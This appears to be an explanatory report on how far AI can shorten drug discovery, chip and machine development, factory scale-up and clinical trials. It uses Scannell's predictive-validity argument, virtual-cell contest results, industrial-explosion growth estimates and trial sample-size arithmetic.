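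Running several mediocre tests in a row doesn't fully make up for lacking a good one. In another of their examples, 10% of candidates would work and each test passes the top 10%. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests at 0.7 need 33 candidates to find one, and three at 0.6 need 70. Four tests need 22 candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and about 739 at 0.3, and at 0.3 half of the final picks are still wrong.

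An extra test can even lead to worse choices of candidates if it repeats the errors of an earlier test. An AI simulation trained on data from cancer cells in a dish will tend to reproduce whatever is unrealistic about those cells, so agreement between the simulation and the dish experiments provides little evidence about what will happen in patients.

The arithmetic is sound, but it's hard to use because nobody knows most of the correlations. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) compares predictive validity to dark matter because both explain a great deal but mostly can't be measured directly. Companies test only a tiny fraction of drug candidates in people, and only those that passed earlier tests, so they don't learn which rejected candidates would have worked. Even distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take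 a sample of hundreds.

### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a total fall of about 100-fold. Scannell and co-workers named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. Eroom is Moore spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

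Over the same period, the industry's tools improved. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, that testing a library of molecules against a protein became ten times cheaper, and that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. If faster research steps were enough, drugs should have become much cheaper to discover.

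They attribute this to a fall in predictive validity. Once a good test has led to a good drug, there is little reason to use it again, while bad tests stay in use for decades because they don't lead to cures. For example, researchers who could measure stomach acid in animals found very effective ulcer drugs and then had no need to look for more. The industry may also have replaced good tests with fast ones. Scannell and colleagues report that researchers looking for antibacterial drugs did better around 1930, testing a few hundred compounds in live animals, than around 2000, screening about ten million against isolated proteins. For hepatitis C, the tests improved. Developing drugs that act directly on the virus was impractical until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells.

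These cases are persuasive, but the overall decline has other causes. Each new drug has to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones, and regulators have become more cautious since the thalidomide disaster. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, written by a biotechnology investor, attributes the decline mainly to the rising cost of clinical trials. Poor prediction could still be part of the explanation, since most of what companies spend per approved drug goes to candidates that fail. Eroom's law describes the cost of developing drugs, so it doesn't directly show that any drug took longer to develop.

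Sources also disagree about whether the decline has stopped. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the number of drugs per dollar has been roughly flat since 2010, while *The Century of Biology* describes a steady, continuing decline. Either way, output per dollar hasn't clearly risen in 15 years, even though tools have improved. The investor's best counterexample is genetics. A drug that imitates a gene variant that protects its carriers from a disease is about two to three times as likely to succeed as other drugs. That gain came from better evidence about people, which fits Scannell's theory.

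Scannell also warned Lubroth that AI trained on results from unrealistic cell and animal tests would produce wrong answers faster. But Scannell and Bosley's model implies that AI would be extremely valuable if it improved the tests. In the table, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 while testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 23% to 52%.

### Protein structure

Prediction has already replaced many experiments in the study of proteins, which are long chains that each fold into a particular shape. Finding the shapes of even a few proteins by experiment could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for nearly every protein in the human body.

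Transformer attributes this success to three advantages. Scientists had spent decades collecting measured structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The program had to produce a single, well-defined output, a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories could already check whether a shape was right. No such database exists for cancer, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell.

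Tools built on AlphaFold have since also made it easier to design proteins. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer treatments, describes one of them, BindCraft, in *AI After Drug Development*. Researchers used to look for a protein fragment that sticks to a chosen target by generating hundreds of thousands of random ones on a computer and keeping the best fits. BindCraft spares them most of that work, at least for well-studied targets. But Mahajan thinks drug developers rarely lack interesting candidates, and that the real problem is the enormous cost of testing them. Neither AlphaFold nor BindCraft predicts whether hitting a target will help a patient.

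### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or a switched-off gene. If such a model were accurate, researchers could simulate thousands of experiments and confirm only the best results in the laboratory. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, has held a public contest for these models since 2025.

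In the first contest, entrants received data on how human stem cells responded when researchers turned down certain genes, and had to predict the effect of turning down others in the same cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. On one of the three measures, the average error across all genes, almost every model did worse than a baseline that predicts the average. The scoring didn't penalize models for doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams stopped trying to improve on that measure. The winners found that purely AI-based methods didn't reliably beat simple statistics, and combined the two. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how the company placed high in the contest with a regression model, a standard statistical tool.

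The 2026 contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants had to predict the effect of turning down genes in six types of cell for which they had seen no such experiment. This is closer to what biologists need, because many cells that matter in disease are difficult or impossible to experiment on. The scale runs from 0, for predicting the same average response to every gene, to 1, for repeating the real experiment.

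The winner, a team from the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.44, and the runner-up scored 0.33. The winning model scored 0.83 for making each gene's effect distinguishable from the rest, but only 0.06 for listing the right set of affected genes, which is often what a biologist most wants to know. The two contests used different tasks and scoring, so their results can't show how fast the models are improving.

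New measurements seem to have mattered a lot. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of new experimental data. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that all top seven teams looked for the answers in real experiments.

Another entry is a small test of Scannell and Bosley's theory. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that gave most of the work to AI agents. Over 34 days the agents tried 4,550 candidate models, but the contest allowed only two official scores a day, and the team used 47 in all. The agents therefore had to build their own practice test to decide which models to submit.

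The first practice test used cells too similar to the training data. It overstated the official score threefold, and its correlation with that score was only 0.24. The agents switched to cells less like the training data, which raised the correlation to 0.79. They later noticed that these cells had been measured in much more detail than the contest's cells, and discarded some of the data to match, which raised the correlation to 0.88. The team's official score rose from 0.10 to 0.23. Wang and colleagues found that most of the large gains followed improvements to the practice test, the software that ran the search or the supply of official scores, and that new kinds of model contributed little.

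This is a single campaign with no control group, and the team finished only 102nd of 807 in the final test. But it shows AI agents improving the predictive validity of their own test, which is what Scannell thinks drug research needs. They could do this only because they kept receiving official results that showed where the practice test was wrong, and in drug development the equivalent results come from trials in people.

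### Predictions about people need data from people

Predicting whether a drug will harm or help a whole person is much harder than predicting which genes respond in a dish. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, though Scannell told Lubroth that nearly all of them had presumably worked well in cells and animals. Mahajan says there is no way yet to simulate a human on a computer. AI has had narrow successes, such as an FDA-approved tool from Artera that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to a hormone-blocking treatment. Artera trained it on tissue samples from earlier phase III trials.

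Better predictions would let developers run fewer and shorter trials, but the data needed to improve predictions have to come from trials, which for now run at their usual speed. Transformer calls the plan "a bit circular". Old trials help less than they could because researchers often measured one or two things in each sample and then threw it away.

Predictions can improve before anyone has a perfect simulation. Genetic studies use differences that already exist between people, so researchers don't have to wait for a trial to create them. Developers could also keep every sample, measure far more in each patient, and run more small early trials, which would give AI much more to learn from.

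But they wouldn't make the feedback fast. In the drug estimate used earlier, phases I and II together take four years, so a decade allows only two full cycles of predicting which drugs will work, trying them in patients and using the results to correct the predictions. The virtual-cell team, by comparison, could get two corrections a day. Each drug cycle could include hundreds of drugs, however, so developers might still learn a great deal from it.

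## Hardware: prototypes, durability tests and factories

Most machines don't need clinical trials, so AI should be able to shorten their development more than it can for drugs. Engineers also know the physical laws that govern most machines, so they can find many design errors by simulation. By late 2026, AI seemed to have sped up chip design, but there was little sign that it had shortened prototype building, durability tests, certification or factory construction.

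### Designing a chip in nine months

Chip designers decide what a chip should do, describe its circuits in code and run simulations to check the code. They then turn the code into a layout that fixes the position of every transistor and wire, and send the layout to the factory, a step called "tape-out". The factory builds the chip in layers on a silicon wafer, which takes about three to four months for the most advanced chips. If the first samples contain a serious error, the designers have to correct it and wait for another batch.

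In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that it developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI reported that the chip took nine months from the start of design to tape-out and credited its own AI models with speeding up the work. *OpenAI发布首颗自研推理芯片Jalapeño，九个月流片创行业最快记录* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, gives 18 to 36 months as the usual time to tape-out for a high-performance chip. That would make Jalapeño's design stage two to four times as fast as usual.

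AI probably doesn't account for all of the speed. Huxiu also points out that the two companies worked side by side instead of handing the design from one to the other, and that the project's leader came from Google's chip team. OpenAI and Broadcom had already been working together for 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025, so the nine months probably leave out a good deal of early work.

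Faster design also shortens only part of the project. Suppose design usually takes 27 months, the middle of Huxiu's range, and making the first chips, testing them and fixing errors takes another 12. Cutting design to nine months would shorten the project from 39 months to 21, making it 1.9 times as fast. Even with instant design, the project would take 12 months, making it 3.25 times as fast. OpenAI's own plans are slower than nine months per chip, with the next generation due in 2028 and a new one each year after that, according to Huxiu.

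AI can design much simpler chips almost by itself. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that took 12 hours to turn a 219-word list of requirements for a processor into a layout ready for tape-out. The processor scored about the same on a standard test as a low-power Intel chip from 2011. The new processor measures 70 micrometers on each side, so about 160,000 copies would fit on an AI chip of 800 square millimeters. The paper reports a finished layout, not a manufactured chip, and making the chip would take a factory as long as making any other on the same production line.

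Designers can also use the time AI saves to improve the chip instead of finishing sooner, though a better chip doesn't shorten the wait for the factory. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño and said it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chipmaker AMD.

Building a new factory takes longer than designing most chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. A new design can normally use an existing production line, so the wait for a factory matters when a chip needs a new manufacturing process or when customers want more chips than existing lines can make.

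### Rockets, aircraft and reactors

SpaceX made 11 test flights of its Starship rocket between April 2023 and October 2025, or about one every three months. None lasted much more than an hour. SpaceX spent nearly all of the time from one launch to the next finding out what had failed, changing the design, building the next rocket and getting permission to fly it. AI could shorten the analysis and redesign, but better robots or a bigger workforce would do more to speed up construction.

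SpaceX could learn from explosions because regulators license uncrewed test flights mainly to protect other people and their property, and don't require the rocket to work. An airliner's manufacturer has to prove that the aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, which takes many more tests and much more paperwork. Boeing launched its 777X airliner program in 2013 and first flew the aircraft in January 2020, then in October 2025 postponed the first delivery to 2027. On that schedule, more than half of the development time comes after the first flight.

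Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. Under Amdahl's law, even perfect AI would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. But the other 70% includes retraining pilots and replacing existing fleets, which happen after a new aircraft enters service, so the estimate is closer to a forecast for the whole industry than for developing one aircraft. It also doesn't account for the possibility that better simulation could reduce the number of physical tests, although Duraisamy accepts that the proportions could change.

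Aviation regulators already allow commercial use of an aircraft to overlap with one long test, which checks for metal fatigue. Engineers put a complete airframe in a rig that bends the wings and pressurizes the cabin, imitating the stresses of a whole flight in minutes. Simulating several lifetimes of flights can still take years. Under US rules, the FAA can certify a large aircraft before this test is complete, as long as no aircraft makes more than half as many flights as the rig has simulated.

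Nuclear reactors can take much longer to build than to license. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a license for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, more than 15 years after the application. An instant review would have saved just under four of those years, making the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, a deadline that would have saved Vogtle about two and a half years.

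Research-level AI might have helped Vogtle more during construction. Building began before the detailed design was complete, and contractors had to redo faulty work. A team with unlimited engineering labor could finish the drawings before building started and check every part against them, although it would still have to pour the concrete. A new type of reactor may also need a new fuel, which engineers have to test under radiation. When the US Department of Energy tested a fuel made of coated particles, it kept the first set of samples in a test reactor for almost three years.

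| | Advanced chip | Airliner | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Circuit design and checking | Aerodynamics, structure, software | Design, safety analysis, construction planning |
| Making | Three to four months per batch | Prototypes and a production line | More than 11 years from license to operation at Vogtle |
| Waiting | Heat and aging tests | Flight tests; fatigue tests partly overlap with use | Years of radiation tests for a new fuel |
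| Permission | No safety certificate for most uses | Five to nine years, including tests | Just under four years at Vogtle |
| AI's effect by late 2026 | Nine months to tape-out, against the usual 18 to 36 | No comparable measurement | No comparable measurement |

Without a regulator, a careful manufacturer of aircraft or reactors would still do many of the tests that certification requires, because a crash or a meltdown would ruin the company. Abolishing certification would therefore save only the part of the certification period spent on documents, on waiting for decisions and on tests that add little. AI can prepare the documents faster under the existing rules, but regulators also need to be able to check them faster.

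Products that can fail without hurting anyone are much easier to bring to market. The maker of a warehouse robot can sell an early version, watch what breaks and improve the next one, so customers do some of the durability testing. Ukraine's manufacturers of small military drones even started without traditional factories, building in workshops, and reached more than two million drones a year.

### Testing ten years of aging in 15 months

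A manufacturer that promises ten years of use can't wait ten years to find out whether the product lasts. Engineers usually speed up the aging with heat, because corrosion, the breakdown of plastics and many other chemical reactions run faster when it's hot. They often estimate the effect with this formula:

*acceleration factor = Q10^((test temperature − use temperature) / 10)*

Q10 is the factor by which aging speeds up with each 10 °C rise in temperature. Suppose engineers want to test the seal on an implant that will spend ten years at body temperature, 37 °C. They put it in salt water at 67 °C and assume a Q10 of 2. The water is 30 °C hotter than the body, so the acceleration factor is 2^3 = 8, and ten years of aging take 120 months / 8 = 15 months.

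A value of 2 is a common rule of thumb, but the true value depends on the material and how it fails. The table shows what happens if the rule is wrong for the seal.

| True Q10 | Acceleration at 67 °C | Aging covered by a 15-month test | Test needed for ten years of aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 times | 4.2 years | 36 months |
| 2 | 8 times | 10 years | 15 months |
| 2.5 | 15.6 times | 19.5 years | 8 months |

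Engineers can measure Q10 by testing the same part at several temperatures. The coolest test gives the best evidence about normal use, but it's the slowest. An AI system with good data on similar materials could reduce the uncertainty about Q10 before that test finishes, though its estimate would be least reliable for a new material.

A hotter test would be faster. At 97 °C, the formula gives a factor of 64, so ten years of aging would take less than two months. But above some temperature the plastic softens or the glue stops holding, and the device fails in a way it never would at 37 °C. The engineers might then reject a good design or spend months fixing a problem that no user would have.

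Heat tests can also miss important failures. A hinge wears out from movement, so engineers test it by opening and closing it thousands of times a day, as long as the rapid motion doesn't overheat it. Tests in salt water can't show how a living body will affect a brain implant, because salt water contains no immune cells or scar tissue.

Testing more units can replace longer testing only when failures happen at random. If a pump is equally likely to fail at any age, running 1,000 pumps for one year gives about as much information as running 100 pumps for ten. But if a rubber seal always fails in its sixth year, 1,000 pumps can run for a year without revealing the problem. AI models couldn't find it in those test results, no matter how many copies were running, though they might predict it from the chemistry of the rubber.

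AI could probably save the most time by preventing failed tests. If a seal leaks in month 14 of a 15-month test, the engineers have to redesign it and start again, so the two tests take 29 months. A system that rejected the bad seal at the design stage would save 14 months. AI might also detect tiny cracks or changes in electrical current long before a part breaks and use them to forecast its life. Engineers would still have to check those forecasts against parts that had actually aged before relying on them where a failure could be dangerous.

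### Factories, parts and power

Most customers can't use a new product until a factory can make copies of the prototype. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that the fastest new factories take six to nine months to build in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months, so reusing old buildings makes up for much of the difference between China and the West.

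A factory's equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Standard machines may arrive within weeks, while specialized ones can take more than a year. In 2025, American buyers of large power transformers, which connect big factories and data centers to the grid, typically waited more than two years. A company can order equipment while still developing the product, but it risks buying the wrong machines if the design changes.

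The supply of a single part can limit robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Each robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers produce about three million of one important type each year, and each humanoid uses six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025.

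Factories can make more reducers, but that takes time too. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, so demand for them jumps, while ordinary people still run the factories. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

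The Second World War offers some evidence of how fast production can grow when money is no obstacle. American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. Even so, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry. Governments at war can also order car factories to make tanks, a power most robot companies don't have. On the other hand, robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in these comparisons.

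### Robots that build robots

Once robots can do nearly all the work in factories, mines and power plants, they can also build more of these facilities and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the result an "industrial explosion". Machines have always needed human workers, so a country with a fixed workforce gains less and less from each machine it adds. This limit disappears if machines can also build robots to do the workers' jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that physical output could then double every few years, or even every few months. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models by Trammell and Korinek (2023), similarly finds that fully automating production would sharply raise growth even without automated research.

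*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. Binder, a researcher at the funding organization Coefficient Giving, started from US government tables for 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He added robots and computers to replace the workers, then calculated how fast all the industries could expand together if they reinvested all their output.

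As a simplified example, suppose $100 worth of factories, machines and robots can make $90 worth of new ones in a year, while $10 worth wears out. The stock grows to $180 in a year and doubles in about 14 months. Binder's tables give a doubling time of roughly a year, which construction delays lengthen to still well under two years. The robots add little to the cost because a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks.

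These figures depend on strong assumptions. People would have to reinvest everything they produce, whereas Americans now consume about four fifths of it. If they reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. The underlying calculation in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* also assumes that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. But growth could also be faster, because Binder assumes no new technology and keeps production methods designed for people. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* notes that a mine without human workers doesn't need offices, driver's cabs or lunches.

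For their numbers to grow without human help, robots also have to build new robots faster than old ones retire. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of the two rates. If robots last five years, about 20 of every 100 retire each year, so those 100 must build more than 20 new ones in that time. In the model, robots may become more productive as their numbers rise, in which case people would have to build only enough of them for growth to sustain itself.

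Reaching a fast growth rate takes time because the economy currently has few useful robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests all its output and receives a share of GDP from the rest of the economy each year. Suppose the sector could grow at 79% a year, compounded continuously, and investors gave it 5% of GDP a year. It would take about five years to accumulate capital worth three times GDP, which is roughly the current ratio in the United States. Giving it 10% would shorten this to about four years. These estimates are optimistic because investors couldn't buy enough of the right machines immediately. In Binder's fuller version, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

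The estimates cover an enormous range, mostly because they assume different technology.

| Source | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots | A jump in demand, human workers and a small starting base |
| Binder | About a year | Full automation, today's methods, everything reinvested |
| Binder | 20 months | The same, with half of output reinvested |
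| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A few years, or even months | Robots replace almost all skilled labor |

Weekly doubling is at the extreme end. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for it in *When will AI transform the physical world?* and describe three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and finally machines build products atom by atom. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to fruit flies and to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under two days. These organisms show that physical objects can copy themselves quickly, but they don't have to make computer chips. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, rightly calls such comparisons weak evidence about AI.

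### Could an industrial explosion stall?

Much of the disagreement is about whether full automation will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up only slowly because of weak links, the tasks that still depend on people. Binder considers what happens once machines can do those tasks. He argues that even if one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before labor ran short. But the freed workers would have to learn the remaining task, and former drivers, for example, couldn't quickly become experts in repairing chip-making equipment.

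Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, so the slower estimate for an economy without fossil fuels matters.

Chips are a more serious worry. In a discussion below *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder argued that chips make up a small share of the machinery an automated economy needs, but conceded that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger industry. A reader objected that more spending might not be enough to expand a very complex industry with long lead times. This is a good objection, because a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production, as the robot reducers show. Robots may be able to use older chips that are easier to make, but this would help less with the data centers that run the most advanced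 AI.

Governments could also refuse to permit automated factories. Binder thinks this would delay growth rather than stop it, since a state or country that allowed them would soon become much richer than its neighbors. That seems more likely for solar panel factories than for reactor factories. People living nearby can object to either, but a reactor also needs a safety license.

An industrial explosion would multiply machines that engineers already know how to build. It could also shorten the development of new machines by providing more prototypes, test rigs and production lines, but the seal in the earlier example would still need its 15 months in hot water. Forecasters have paid much less attention to the effects on specific technologies than to the growth of the whole economy. Epoch AI could think of only one public estimate of what abundant robot labor would mean for a specific technology,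 Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks. Solar panels are a favorable case because they are small, identical and already mass-produced.

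## Why clinical trials take years

Human trials take about half the development time of a drug or a complex implant. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so much better drugs would get through them much faster. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a better drug is more likely to pass its trials but doesn't make them run faster. Trial statistics support Amodei on how many patients a trial needs and Teslo on how long researchers have to follow them.

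### From first contract to final report

Before a trial begins, the sponsor (the company or institution behind it) chooses hospitals, signs a contract with each and obtains ethics approval. The hospitals then recruit patients, often only a few at a time. Doctors treat the patients and follow them for a set period, or until enough of them have died, relapsed or had another event the trial counts. Finally, staff correct errors in the data, lock the database to prevent changes, and analyze the results.

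| Stage | Typical length | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7 months in phase III | Draft the protocol, contracts and ethics applications; choose hospitals with enough suitable patients |
| Recruitment | 16 months | Search medical records for suitable patients; identify needlessly strict entry rules |
| Treatment and follow-up | Weeks to many years | Little, unless an earlier measurement can replace the final outcome |
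| Analysis | 1 to 7 months | Nearly all of it |

The start-up figure comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD). Its average start-up time for phase III trials rose from 163 days in 2011–2015 to 211 days in 2016–2021, according to CenterWatch's *Phase 3 Trials Significantly Rising in Complexity, Says CSDD* (2023). In an earlier Tufts survey, activities such as agreeing contracts and budgets took 61% of the time from looking for hospitals to being ready to start, according to CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018). An AI system can draft a contract in minutes, but the sponsor and the hospital still have to agree on a price.

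Recruitment has also slowed. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to the IQVIA executive writing in *Applied Clinical Trials*. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes the increase largely to the number of cancer trials, which recruit slowly. Only about 20% of trials find all their patients on schedule, according to *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*.

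Even a small trial can take years if researchers have to follow each patient for a long time. *Short-course radiation followed by mFOLFOX-6 plus avelumab for locally-advanced rectal adenocarcinoma* describes the plan for a trial of 44 cancer patients in Lebanon and Jordan. The researchers allowed 18 months for recruitment, three years for following each patient, and seven months between the last visit and the final report. If an AI system had found all 44 patients on the first day, the planned timeline would have shrunk from about five years to just over three and a half.

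Suppose a more typical trial spends seven months on start-up, 16 on recruitment, 12 on following the last patient to join and three on analysis, for a total of 38 months. Recruitment and follow-up together take 28 months, which matches the 854 days that Tufts CSDD found for carrying out a pivotal trial in 2014–2018, as reported in CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue*. If AI halved start-up and recruitment and made analysis instant, the trial would take 23.5 months, a speed-up factor of 1.6. If start-up, recruitment and analysis all took no time, the 12 months of follow-up would remain, and the speed-up factor would be 3.2.

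### Weak drugs need large trials

Follow-up might be shorter if drugs worked better. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects. Researchers need a huge trial to tell such a small benefit from chance, and regulators must weigh it against the side effects. Drugs that work very well get through faster. Amodei's example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months but, he thinks, could have taken about two.

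Amodei repeated the argument in his 2026 interview with Patel, saying that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo quotes him as predicting one-year trials, but in the transcript Patel, not Amodei, supposes that they take a year. Amodei does mention a delay of about one year from start to finish for a drug in his essay, and he considers it compatible with his forecast for biology.

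Statisticians have a standard formula for how much evidence a trial needs when it counts events such as deaths or heart attacks in two groups of equal size:

*events needed = 4 × (z1 + z2)² / (ln HR)²*

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated ones. A drug that cuts the risk by 20% has a hazard ratio of 0.8. The usual value of z1 is 1.96, which keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%. Setting z2 to 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these values, the numerator is about 31.4.

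The last column of the table assumes that 5% of untreated patients have an event each year and that researchers follow everyone for two years.

| Reduction in risk | Events needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 630 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 65 | 870 |
| 80% | 12 | 200 |

(The formula is only rough when the number of events is as small as 12.)

A trial of a drug that halves the risk needs about a tenth as many events, and about an eighth as many patients, as a trial of one that cuts it by 20%. The sponsor could instead still enroll 7,000 patients and reach the 65 events it needs after about three months rather than two years. But it would first have to recruit all 7,000, so most sponsors would probably choose the smaller trial.

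AI could achieve the same gain with an existing drug by identifying the patients it helps. Suppose a drug halves the risk for 40% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average reduction is 20%, so a trial open to everyone needs about 630 events. A trial restricted to the patients who respond needs about 65. Noetik, the company where Mahajan works, is trying to predict which patients will respond to cancer drugs.

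### Slow diseases and late side effects

A strong effect saves much less time when the endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures, takes years to appear. Even if a drug completely prevented Alzheimer's disease in healthy 50-year-olds, a five-year trial would not show it. Very few people develop the disease before 65, so almost everyone in both groups would still be well when the trial ended.

One reader replied to Teslo on Asimov Press that if every patient with a chronic disease became perfectly healthy within a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies. That seems right for people who are already visibly ill, but not for prevention trials, where participants start out healthy and success means they stay that way.

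Trials also need enough people to detect rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one person in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 people take it without a single case is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Researchers therefore need about 3,000 treated people without a case to be 95% confident that a harm is rarer than one in 1,000. To be as confident that it is rarer than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 people without a case.

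These numbers are the same however well the drug works. In the table above, a drug that cuts the risk by 80% needs only 200 patients to prove its benefit, half of them on a placebo. If none of the 100 people who took the drug had a particular side effect, researchers could conclude only that it affects fewer than about 3% of people. Patients with a deadly cancer might accept that uncertainty, but healthy people taking a pill to prevent heart disease probably wouldn't. For an excellent drug against a mild condition, the search for side effects would determine the trial's size.

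Adding more people to a trial doesn't reveal harms that take years to develop. The FDA approved alendronate, a drug that strengthens bones, in 1995, but didn't require a warning about unusual thigh bone fractures until 2010. These fractures mostly occur after several years of use. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines recommend that at least 100 people have taken the drug for a year. A longer requirement would catch more late harms but also delay every safe drug.

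### Success, strength and speed

Teslo separates the chance that a drug succeeds from how quickly a trial produces data. That speed depends on how fast hospitals can recruit patients, how long the disease takes to respond and what regulators require. A sponsor's greater confidence in the drug does not change any of these factors.

Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Better predictions would spare a sponsor many of those failed trials. They only partly address Amodei's argument, which is about the size of the effect, because only a larger effect reduces the number of patients a successful trial needs. A new blood-pressure pill might be almost certain to work but only slightly better than the old ones, and proving that would still take thousands of patients.

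Teslo also objects that researchers run trials to learn as well as to confirm. Even a molecule that was certain to work would need early trials to find the right dose. Those trials also supply the human data that AI predictions depend on, so Teslo wants many more of them.

Slow trials also influence which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumors. The FDA accepted an early measurement in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23%. If AI makes discovery cheap but trials stay slow, companies may develop most of their new drugs for diseases where results can be measured quickly and neglect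 aging, where the benefits take decades to measure.

### Osteoporosis

Teslo's best evidence that good prediction isn't enough to make companies keen to develop drugs is osteoporosis, which weakens bones and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that protect the rats' bones usually protect people's. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases, but she counts only two osteoporosis candidates in late-stage trials.

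Teslo writes that trials of drugs to prevent fractures typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because even people with weak bones don't break them very often. The events formula gives numbers of a similar size. If 1% of untreated patients break a hip each year and a drug prevents 40% of these fractures, the trial needs to record about 120 fractures, which means following 5,000 people for three years.

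The better the existing treatment, the harder it is to prove a further improvement. Suppose the drug in this example becomes the standard treatment and a new one has to beat it by 20%. The trial then needs 630 fractures, which are rarer because everyone is getting an effective drug, so it would have to follow about 39,000 people for three years. Real trials can manage with fewer people because they also count more common fractures, such as those of the spine.

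Osteoporosis drugs are strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials short. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, because their effects are only moderate. By the formula, a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that prevented 80% of hip fractures would need to record only 12 fractures, which would mean following about 700 people for three years. Such a trial would be far cheaper and quicker to recruit. To shorten the three years as well, the sponsor would have to enroll more people or measure something other than fractures.

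### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign that researchers accept in place of the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density, which doctors can measure with a scan. A trial that measures density needs far fewer people than one that counts fractures, because it gets a measurement from every participant, while only a few break a bone.

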